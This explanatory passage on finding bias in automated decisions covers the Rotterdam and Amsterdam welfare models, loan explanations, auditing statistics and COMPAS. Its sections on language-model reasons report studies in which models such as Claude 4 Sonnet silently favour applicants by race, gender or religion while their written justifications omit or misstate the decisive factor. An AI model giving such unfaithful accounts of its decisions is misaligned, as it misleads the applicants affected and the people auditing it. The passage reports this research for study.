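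The legal scholar Chander (2017), in *The Racist Algorithm?*, goes further and calls for "a transparency of inputs and results" in place of transparency about the design. He thinks programmers rarely write discrimination into software, because they have to spell out each instruction and colleagues review their work, and that most bias comes from data about an unequal society. Investigators should therefore check whether Black people or women get worse results than others with the same relevant characteristics. He adds that publishing a neutral-looking algorithm may even help its owner, such as the lender in the second town, defend against accusations of discrimination.

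Chander is right that a table of results would immediately show the difference between the two towns. But he was too quick to doubt that hiring software would guess an applicant's race from a name such as Lakisha. He reasoned that nobody would dare to program it to, but a language model can associate names with race without that instruction. This strengthens his case for looking at results and makes the absence of a discriminatory line of code even less reassuring than he supposed.

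His remedy is also incomplete, because a table of results cannot show why a system treats groups differently or what its owner should change. If a system contains an explicit rule, the code is much better evidence of it than a ratio with several possible explanations.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Two Dutch cities have given outsiders unusually full access to their systems. From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. It selected about 1,000 people a year for investigation. Some had to send in bank statements, and others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

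Journalists at Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries to obtain such a model. Rotterdam first released the code that trained its model, the list of variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After about a year of negotiation, it also released the finished model. It withheld the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists then found real records that the city had accidentally disclosed in the source code of the web page displaying the charts. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that six years passed between the model's introduction and a full public account of it.

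The variable list alone showed that somebody had chosen to let age and sex affect the scores, since both were among the 315 inputs. About 20 variables concerned language, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already concluded that selecting people as high-risk based on their language is indirect discrimination on grounds of origin.

The list could not show how the model used these inputs. The model was a stack of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, such as whether they were female. Nobody could work through up to 4,500 questions and add up the answers by eye, so the journalists had to run the model. Lighthouse Reports describes two tests. One used the original data to compare the scores of people who differed in some characteristic, such as men and women. The other used two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone was set to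 male in one and female in the other.

| Characteristic | Comparing people as they were | Changing only that characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (with one child) |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to get a high score | More than 1.5 times as likely |

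The first two rows show that correlated inputs can make average scores overstate or understate a penalty. Most of the apparent penalty for parents came from other facts about them, such as their relationship history. For women, other facts offset about half the penalty, so the average scores understated how much the model penalised them for being women. The journalists suggest that women may have had better Dutch, which lowered their scores.

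Changing several characteristics at once had larger effects. When the journalists set everyone in the data to be a migrant mother, a high score was more than five times as likely as when they set everyone to be a single Dutch man. These tests can create improbable people, such as someone over 60 with a small child, but the journalists got similar results for most tests when they repeated them on artificial data.

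Age affected the scores more than any other factor, and younger people scored higher. Yet the leaked records showed that the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The code and the model could not have revealed that the scores for young people were based on so few examples.

The released code included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script, but anyone who read only the code might reasonably have concluded that the city tested its model for bias.

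The largest gap in what the city released was the labels recording who had actually broken the rules. Without them, the journalists could not compare false positive rates or calibration between men and women. Internal documents showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

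Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after changing the selection of variables four times. The city accepted the general findings, said its own assessments had found bias it could not remove, and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It is unclear when officials first knew about the bias. Knowing the date would help to distinguish carelessness from tolerated bias.

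### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. It was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers did and to treat groups fairly. The city chose an interpretable type of model with 15 inputs, none of which explicitly referred to sex, race or another protected attribute. When journalists asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city complied at once, according to Lighthouse Reports.

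The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model depend heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
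| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. Amsterdam decided to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant's file had needed investigation and more weight to those in which it had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

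From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on real applications, nearly 1,600 of them, according to an article published by the Pulitzer Center. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

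Nobody could have predicted this reversal by reading the model, although it was far easier to read than Rotterdam's. The corrected version had looked fair on one set of applicants and unfair on the next, much as the income rule does in the two towns. Lighthouse could explain the excess of investigations, which suggested that the cut-off was too low, but it could not explain the new pattern of bias. With so few applications, chance may have played some part.

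The journalists found that full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged before the correction for nationality, and that the correction widened the gap. The city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. The journalists needed results broken down by parenthood to find this bias, and those results were not in the code.

Smart Check's bias was inadvertent, and Amsterdam found most of it through its own testing. But stopping the pilot did not end the unequal treatment, because applications went back to caseworkers whom the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

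### What disclosure gains and what it costs

Disclosure plausibly deters designed bias, but this is largely untested. Chander observes that a programmer who writes a discriminatory rule has to worry about hackers, disgusted colleagues and lawsuits. Publication would expose the rule to many more readers. It would probably deter explicit rules far more than it would deter masking, because someone who chose a neutral-looking variable could still give an innocent reason for it.

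The evidence for the value of expert scrutiny is better. The Rotterdam journalists found that nobody had run a particular bias test and that the training data included too few young people, and outside experts could see how badly the model performed. This took nearly two years and specialised skills, so people who merely receive a copy of a model are unlikely to achieve as much.

Disclosure can also help people contest decisions. Rudin gives the example of a judge who does not realise that a risk score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which a readable model would make obvious. People also have no reason to challenge a model unless they know it has flagged them. In Rotterdam, government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had done so, according to an article on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

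Public bodies' most common objection to disclosure is that it will help people cheat. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* reports that when a campaign group asked which indicators SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, looked for, the ministry replied that potential lawbreakers would then know which stored data to concentrate on. Kroll and colleagues make the same argument about tax audits. Neither the ministry's reply nor their article includes a measurement of how much disclosure increases cheating.

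The risk of manipulation must depend on the variable. Kroll and colleagues expect people to manipulate inputs that are easy to change and only loosely related to what the system measures. Annual income is harder to change, and nobody can change their age, which mattered most in Rotterdam's model. An agency could therefore often publish some of its variables even if it had good reason to withhold others. Some responses to a published rule are also welcome. If borrowers pay off their debts to improve their scores, the lender has less risk.

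Rudin's point about profits implies that companies have something to lose by disclosing trade secrets. But a secret formula can be valuable to its owner even if it is no better than a public one. Chander argues that protecting a trade secret is not an adequate reason to withhold an explanation when a government decision seriously affects someone's life. This is persuasive for welfare and bail, because people cannot go elsewhere for these decisions. A private lender has a stronger claim to keep its formula secret from competitors, but not from a court or regulator.

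**Privacy.** Rotterdam's accidental disclosure shows how releasing data can put privacy at risk. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they described real people on welfare in such detail that an acquaintance might well have recognised them. The journalists restricted access to the data and decided to delete it after publication, but less careful recipients might not have done so.

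European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the city reduced the risk by running tests the journalists had designed on its own computers and returning only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, and they suggest that the arrangement could become a model for examining other public systems. The arrangement would be more convincing if an independent body ran the tests.

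## Do explanations of single decisions reveal bias?

Applicants rarely see a decision system's code or weights, but many receive an explanation of their own result. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to Ana, who has high debts, wants a large loan, has been in her job for years and went to a women's college. The bank adds up risk points and refuses anyone with 100 or more.

| Fact | Points on the scorecard | Ana's points |
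|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 60 | 60 |
| High debts | 25 | 25 |
| Women's college | 15 | 15 |
| Large loan | 10 | 10 |
| Less than a year in the job | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 110 |

### Three ways to explain a refusal

An *input-influence explanation* shows how far each input moved the score, usually as a bar chart. Ana's longest bar is for her debts, at 25 points, and the next is for her college, at 15. With a scorecard, the bars show the points themselves. In a more complicated model, the effect of one input depends on the others, so software has to estimate each bar. The bars, like the weights behind them, can mislead when inputs are closely correlated.

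A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have altered the result. The bank would lend to Ana if she did not have high debts, which would give her 85 points, or if she had gone to a different college, which would give her 95. Asking for a smaller loan would not be enough, because she would still have 100. Ana can do something about her debts but not about her college, so a notice would sensibly mention the debts. The notice would be true and useful, but she would not learn from it that her college also counted against her.

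The bank could instead have a language model decide the application and write a few sentences explaining why. Unlike a bar chart or a counterfactual, this explanation isn't calculated from a formula. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its decision, without access to information about how that process worked. The explanation may be a good account of the decision or merely a plausible one.

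*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the decision, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, looked for unsound reasons by asking small open models to choose between possible answers to quiz questions and say what was missing from one they rejected. In about 32% of specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the text. When a complaint was correct, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not hold in a second group.

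### What people do with an explanation

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether input-influence explanations help people notice and correct bias. They used about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women repaid on time. They also invented universities for the borrowers, including some women's colleges. They trained simple models on this data, some with gender as an input and some with university. The models learned to mark down women or graduates of women's colleges.

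The researchers recruited 369 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing website and kept the 350 who passed attention checks. Each participant judged ten loan applicants, learned that the model was biased, and then judged ten more. Each profile showed the model's prediction, the applicant's gender or university, and five other facts, such as loan size and occupation. In every set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67.

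There were six groups.

| Profile included | What participants learned halfway through | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | The model's bias | 51 people | 68 people |
| University | The model's bias | 45 people | 69 people |
| University | The model's bias, and which colleges women mostly attend | 48 people | 69 people |

Participants rated the model's fairness on a five-point scale. The researchers also calculated a selection-rate ratio from each participant's own decisions.

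| What changed | Profile included | Fairness rating | Ratio of women's to men's approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | Gender | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| Explanations added | University | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | Gender | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | University | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, with explanations | University | −0.66 | +0.16 |
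| Bias and correlation disclosed, without explanations | University | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |

Explanations exposed the direct bias. When the explanation included a bar for gender, people rated the model as much less fair, and more of them cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. A bar for university had no such effect, although the model's use of university produced much the same bias. One participant concluded that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

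Explanations also made people's decisions less equal, whether or not they had noticed the bias. The share of women they approved fell by 13 percentage points when the profile showed gender and by 7 points when it showed university, while approvals of men did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Even after learning about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

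A lender that tracked only accuracy would have counted the explanations as a success. They raised measured accuracy by 4 points in the gender version and 2 points in the university version, because women did repay late more often in the invented data.

Disclosing the bias and the correlation helped people who were already seeing explanations, mostly by undoing the harm the explanations had done. People who had both explanations and disclosure recognised the university bias better than people who had neither, but their approval ratio was only 0.03 higher, which was not significant. The true effect of disclosure may be even smaller, because every group learned about the bias before the second set and some of the improvement could have come from practice.

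These participants were not loan officers, and they saw one applicant at a time, but their willingness to follow a biased model is not unusual. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice that favoured some races. They followed the advice up to 90% of the time, even when it was only moderately biased.

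### What language models leave out of their reasons

The charts in the Prosper study at least showed every input that participants could see on the profile, whereas a language model's written reasons may omit the decisive input.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. With a simple prompt that told the models not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared,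 always in favour of Black and female applicants.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in any of the models' justifications. The researchers looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. Changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed the decision for 63 résumés, but the reasoning did not acknowledge this in any of these cases. The instruction not to discriminate may have helped cause these omissions by discouraging the models from mentioning race or gender.

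Removing names would not have solved the problem. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, the open models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

Asking for reasons before the decision removed the racial gap in one setting, but it came back when the model had to be highly selective. Changing the open models internally worked better. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that tracks race. As the model read a résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along that direction:

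new numbers = old numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1, including when the college was the only hint of race. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a commercial model cannot make this change because it has no access to the model's internal numbers.

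### Searching for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance which factors to test, and they chose race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that models use but do not mention.

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect a decision.
2. For each factor, software writes two versions of many applications, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes or reverses it.
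3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The software reports the factor if it pushes decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

They applied this to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The effects below are percentage-point differences in acceptance rates.

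| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other unmentioned factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336 applications) | 2.8 to 5.1, in five models | 2.7 to 5.1, in five models | Spanish: 4.0, in one model |
| Loans (2,500) | 1.5 to 2.8, in five models | 2.0 to 6.0, in two models | Good English: 2.1 to 4.8, in three; formal tone: 3.3 to 4.4, in two; minority religion: 3.7, in one |
| University admissions (1,500) | 2.6 to 6.0, in three models | 2.6 to 5.8, in four models | None |

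All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial or ethnic effects favoured minorities. Good English and a formal tone helped loan applicants, which could disadvantage immigrants whose finances are just as sound.

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It justified the rejection by treating the applicant's debts, relative to income, as an insurmountable problem, and the approval by finding that good credit outweighed the same debts. Anyone who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable. Across all the decisions that changed with religion, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

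Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics much more openly. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But this openness does not show that its decisions were fair. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, while in lending it would note the background and call it irrelevant, a claim that readers cannot check from the explanation.

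The method has weaknesses. The software that writes the paired applications sometimes changes more than it should, and a quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors. A language model judged whether the reasons cited a factor, and it agreed with human readers 84% of the time. About a third of the reported effects have a margin of error that includes zero. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any unmentioned factor that shifts decisions, even a legitimate one, so they treat each result as something to investigate further. The main finding is still convincing, because gender and race appeared as factors in all three tasks and in models from several companies.

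### Whether newer models differ

The gaps in hiring decisions seem to be shrinking. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points. Later models either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) also found no significant effects in the newer GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, but they warn that random variation in these models' scores could hide a small bias.

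Results are less reassuring for other groups and other questions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that language models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones, and traces this to the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés and found that estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Part of that gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

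The evidence of silent bias comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Gao and colleagues accepted only one-word answers, and Ul Haq and colleagues analysed scores, so neither study shows whether newer models give more complete reasons. Developers may be able to improve on the older models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning a factor when it changed the decision and for leaving it out when it did not. Some employers may no longer get written reasons, because the cheaper "decision models" that Ul Haq and colleagues also tested return only a score.

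### Why one decision cannot show a pattern

Even a perfect explanation of a single decision may not reveal bias. If the lender with the income rule refuses a woman who earns 35,000, it can truthfully tell her in either town that 40,000 would have been enough. The explanation is complete, but she would need to know about the other applicants to tell whether her town had equal approval rates or the ratio of 0.5.

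Most individual decisions are also unaffected by a bias that is real on average. Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point preference for minority religions amounts to a net difference of 37 approvals per 1,000 applications, so nobody could find it by studying a single applicant's decision.

An applicant can test a system by changing one fact and applying again, as the woman who exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age limit did. This works well for detecting a fixed rule, but it gives weaker evidence about a language model, which can give different answers to identical applications. Ul Haq and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol score the same CVs seven times and treated the five with the best average scores in each pool as the correct shortlist. In a typical run, 18% of these CVs missed the top five, compared with 30% for GPT-6 Luna. A candidate who gets a better result after changing the name on a CV may therefore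 owe it to chance.

Finally, an organisation under scrutiny can supply explanations that make an unfair system look fair, so investigators need evidence that it does not control.

### Connecting one decision to a group

Sonna and Grastien, who define proxies using logic, offer a partial way round this limit. They explain a decision by finding a *sufficient reason*, a minimal set of facts that guarantees the same result for anyone who shares them. To find Ana's, start with everything the bank knows about her and remove one fact at a time. If the bank could then approve somebody who matches her on the remaining facts, put the fact back. Her years in the job and the size of her loan both drop out, which leaves high debts and a women's college:

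60 + 25 + 15 = 100

Anyone with these two facts scores at least 100 points and is refused. The reason does not mention gender, but if only women attend the college, it can apply only to women, and Sonna and Grastien would classify it as proxy discrimination. Ana's bar chart also included the college, but it did not show that no man could be refused for this reason.

The crucial fact, that only women attend the college, comes from outside the decision. Sonna and Grastien prove that their method cannot identify any proxy without knowing something about how the protected attribute relates to other facts. They also prove that where a proxy exists, a system that uses the protected attribute and one that does not can make identical decisions about every real person. Checking whether gender appears in an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether the system treats women differently.

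The approach allows no exceptions, and it also does not show how many women the bank turns away. It is most useful for finding a suspicious rule that an investigator can then test on many applicants.

### Correcting errors and appealing

Explanations are much better at helping individuals than at exposing group bias. If Ana's chart shows 25 points for debts she paid off last year, she can spot the mistake and ask the bank to correct it. Such mistakes must be common if Rudin is right about how often long forms contain typing errors. Information about a single case can also expose direct discrimination. The man whom a Finnish credit company refused had a strong claim once it was clear that he would have qualified if he had been a woman.

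Language models' written explanations also have some value, despite their omissions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict its decisions in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can be informative about most of a model's behavior and still omit the factor that matters to a discrimination claim.

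A correct explanation of a refusal may not tell applicants everything they need to change before reapplying. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has savings over the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A small language model correctly explained that the family had too much money. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

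When several independent reasons each justify a refusal, an explanation helps only if it covers all of them. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. For refusals with more than one reason, the five most advanced models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of cases that an applicant could have succeeded by changing them. Some smaller models did far worse, though nearly all of them improved when the prompt asked for every rule that caused the refusal. Checking that the stated reasons were correct barely helped identify the useless explanations, but a capable model could identify them when asked whether acting on the advice would work.

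The bank refused Ana a loan because of two facts together, so she could get the loan just by paying off her debts. The bank would still add 15 points to the score of the next applicant from a women's college.

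## How do auditors find bias in a system's decisions?

An auditor who never sees the bank's scorecard could still find signs of the 15 points for a women's college by comparing how often the bank refuses women and men. Auditors use four main methods, which need different kinds of access.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes by group | Decisions and each person's group | Whether relevant differences between applicants explain the gap |
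| Comparing errors by group | The same, plus what later happened to people | People whose later behaviour nobody recorded |
| Paired tests that change one cue | A way to submit invented applications | Bias that works through the rest of the application |
| Internal audit | The organisation's data, model and documents | Anything the organisation did not record |

Outside auditors mostly work with what an organisation agrees to share. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that sharing fewer records, or anonymising them, can make estimates of group differences much less reliable. Adding random noise to protect privacy distorts group totals less, but an auditor with only totals cannot check new explanations for a difference between groups.

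### Counting who gets selected

The best-known test of outcomes is the four-fifths rule. Guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as evidence of disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected the EEOC's guidelines in June 2026, but the ratio is still a convenient way to describe a gap between groups.

Suppose two employers each select 40% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, but one has ten times as many applicants. The ratio of selection rates is 0.75 for both, which is below four-fifths.

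| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 400 of 1,000 | 40 of 100 |
| Selected from group B | 60 of 200 | 6 of 20 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.60 to 0.94 | 0.37 to 1.53 |

The z statistic compares the gap with the differences that chance would usually produce if both groups had the same prospects:

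z = (rate for A − rate for B) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ n_A + 1 ÷ n_B)]

Here p is the share of all applicants selected (0.383 at both employers), and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in groups A and B.

Large employer: 0.10 ÷ √[0.383 × 0.617 × (1 ÷ 1,000 + 1 ÷ 200)] = 0.10 ÷ 0.038 = 2.7

Small employer: 0.10 ÷ √[0.383 × 0.617 × (1 ÷ 100 + 1 ÷ 20)] = 0.10 ÷ 0.119 = 0.8

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap as big as the large employer's less than 1% of the time, and one as big as the small employer's about 40% of the time.

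At the large employer, the observed ratio is below four-fifths, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference in selection rates. The underlying ratio could still be 0.8 or higher, because the interval reaches 0.94. The auditor also can't yet conclude that the employer discriminated, because the applicants may have differed in relevant ways.

At the small employer, the auditor can report the gap in this round of hiring but can't say whether it would continue. If the employer had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 1. But the auditor also shouldn't report that the audit found no bias, since the data are compatible with a ratio as low as 0.37. The auditor should collect more data.

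Very large samples create the opposite problem. If an employer selects 40,000 of 100,000 people from group A and 7,600 of 20,000 from group B, the ratio is 0.95, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but z is 5.3. The gap of two percentage points is almost certainly real, but the z-score doesn't show whether it is large enough to matter.

The same difficulties arise with real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models scored about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. The researchers first removed names and other personal details, and they counted a candidate as selected if the score reached that model's median. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates, a ratio of 0.77. The margin of error was ±0.07, so the true ratio could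 be above or below four-fifths.

GPT-4o treated men and women almost identically, with a ratio of 0.997, so an audit of gender alone would have missed the racial gap. When the researchers compared combinations of race and gender, the ratio fell below 0.8 for all nine language models. This is partly an effect of the method, because the worst ratio tends to fall by chance as auditors compare more groups.

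The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and the company's product performed best, with a lowest ratio of 0.906. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the company had chosen the data and run the test.

### When nobody recorded race

All these calculations require knowing each person's group. American mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about race, but lenders generally may not ask people who apply for a credit card or car loan, so auditors of those lenders usually estimate each applicant's race.

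The CFPB described one common method in 2014. It starts with census figures for the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives. With two groups, the formula is

chance of B = (s_B × d_B) ÷ (s_B × d_B + s_A × d_A)

where s is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and d is the share of the group's members who live in that neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with a surname belong to group B. The neighbourhood is home to 1 in 1,000 members of B and 4 in 1,000 members of A. The chance that this applicant belongs to B is

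(0.6 × 0.001) ÷ (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.004) = 27%

The address has outweighed the surname. The method also assumes that, within each group, people's surnames tell you nothing about where they live.

The resulting errors can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants from the east of a town and 50% from the west, regardless of group. Group A has 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom live in the east, and group B has 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom live in the west.

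| How the auditor assigns groups | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 74% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Estimates that mislabel a random fifth of each group | 70% | 60% | 0.85 |
| Estimates that label everyone in the east A and everyone in the west B | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |

Both sets of estimates are correct for 80% of people. Random errors mix the groups and raise the ratio above four-fifths, so the bank passes a test it should fail. Errors that depend on the address exaggerate the gap, because the auditor has in effect compared two districts. Estimates from surname and address can contain both kinds of error, so an auditor cannot assume that they consistently overstate or understate the gap.

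Official records are better if an auditor can get them. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a simple set of rules to give more than 350,000 students a risk score for receiving grants they were not entitled to. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how the organisation Algorithm Audit examined the rules using DUO's data and group totals on country of birth and origin from the national statistics office. The totals pointed to a disadvantage for students with a non-European migration background. A second audit used a tool that needs no data on origin to look for clusters of people who are treated unusually, and it pointed to similar groups.

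### Comparing similar people

After finding a gap, an auditor usually wants to compare similar applicants. In the town above, the gap disappears when the auditor compares people from the same district, because the bank approves 80% of both groups in the east and 50% of both in the west. If people in the west are worse risks, the bank has some defence. But if the bank uses district because of who lives there, controlling for district hides the discrimination, because district is how the bank discriminates.

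Less obvious controls raise the same problem. Comparing borrowers with the same credit history assumes that credit history is a fair measure, and comparing defendants with the same number of past arrests assumes the same about arrests. Statistics can show how much of a gap remains after each control, but somebody has to decide which differences between people justify treating them differently.

The Apple Card inquiry relied on this kind of comparison. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit on the card was 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, deliberate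 or unintended.

The department found that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one is only an additional user on the other's card. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which left customers unable to tell why their limits differed.

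Outsiders could not tell from the couple's two credit limits whether the bank had discriminated against women, because they could not see the couple's credit files or other applicants' results. The department had access to both, so its finding is strong evidence that the bank did not treat women worse because of their sex. The finding is weaker evidence about whether credit records themselves put women at a disadvantage. If women have thinner records because banks used to put accounts in their husbands' names, comparing people with similar records will not reveal that disadvantage.

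### COMPAS and the two kinds of error

To compare errors, an auditor has to know what happened after the prediction. ProPublica's journalists did this for COMPAS without help from its maker, Northpointe. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used Florida's open-records law to obtain the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County.

The auditors kept the 11,757 people the county had scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had a matching error. The auditors counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The final comparison covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

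| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| All who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to get a low one. Northpointe replied, based on the third row, that a medium or high score meant roughly the same risk for both groups, which statisticians call *predictive parity*. ProPublica answered that this may satisfy judges, who are the product's customers,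 but that it looks very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

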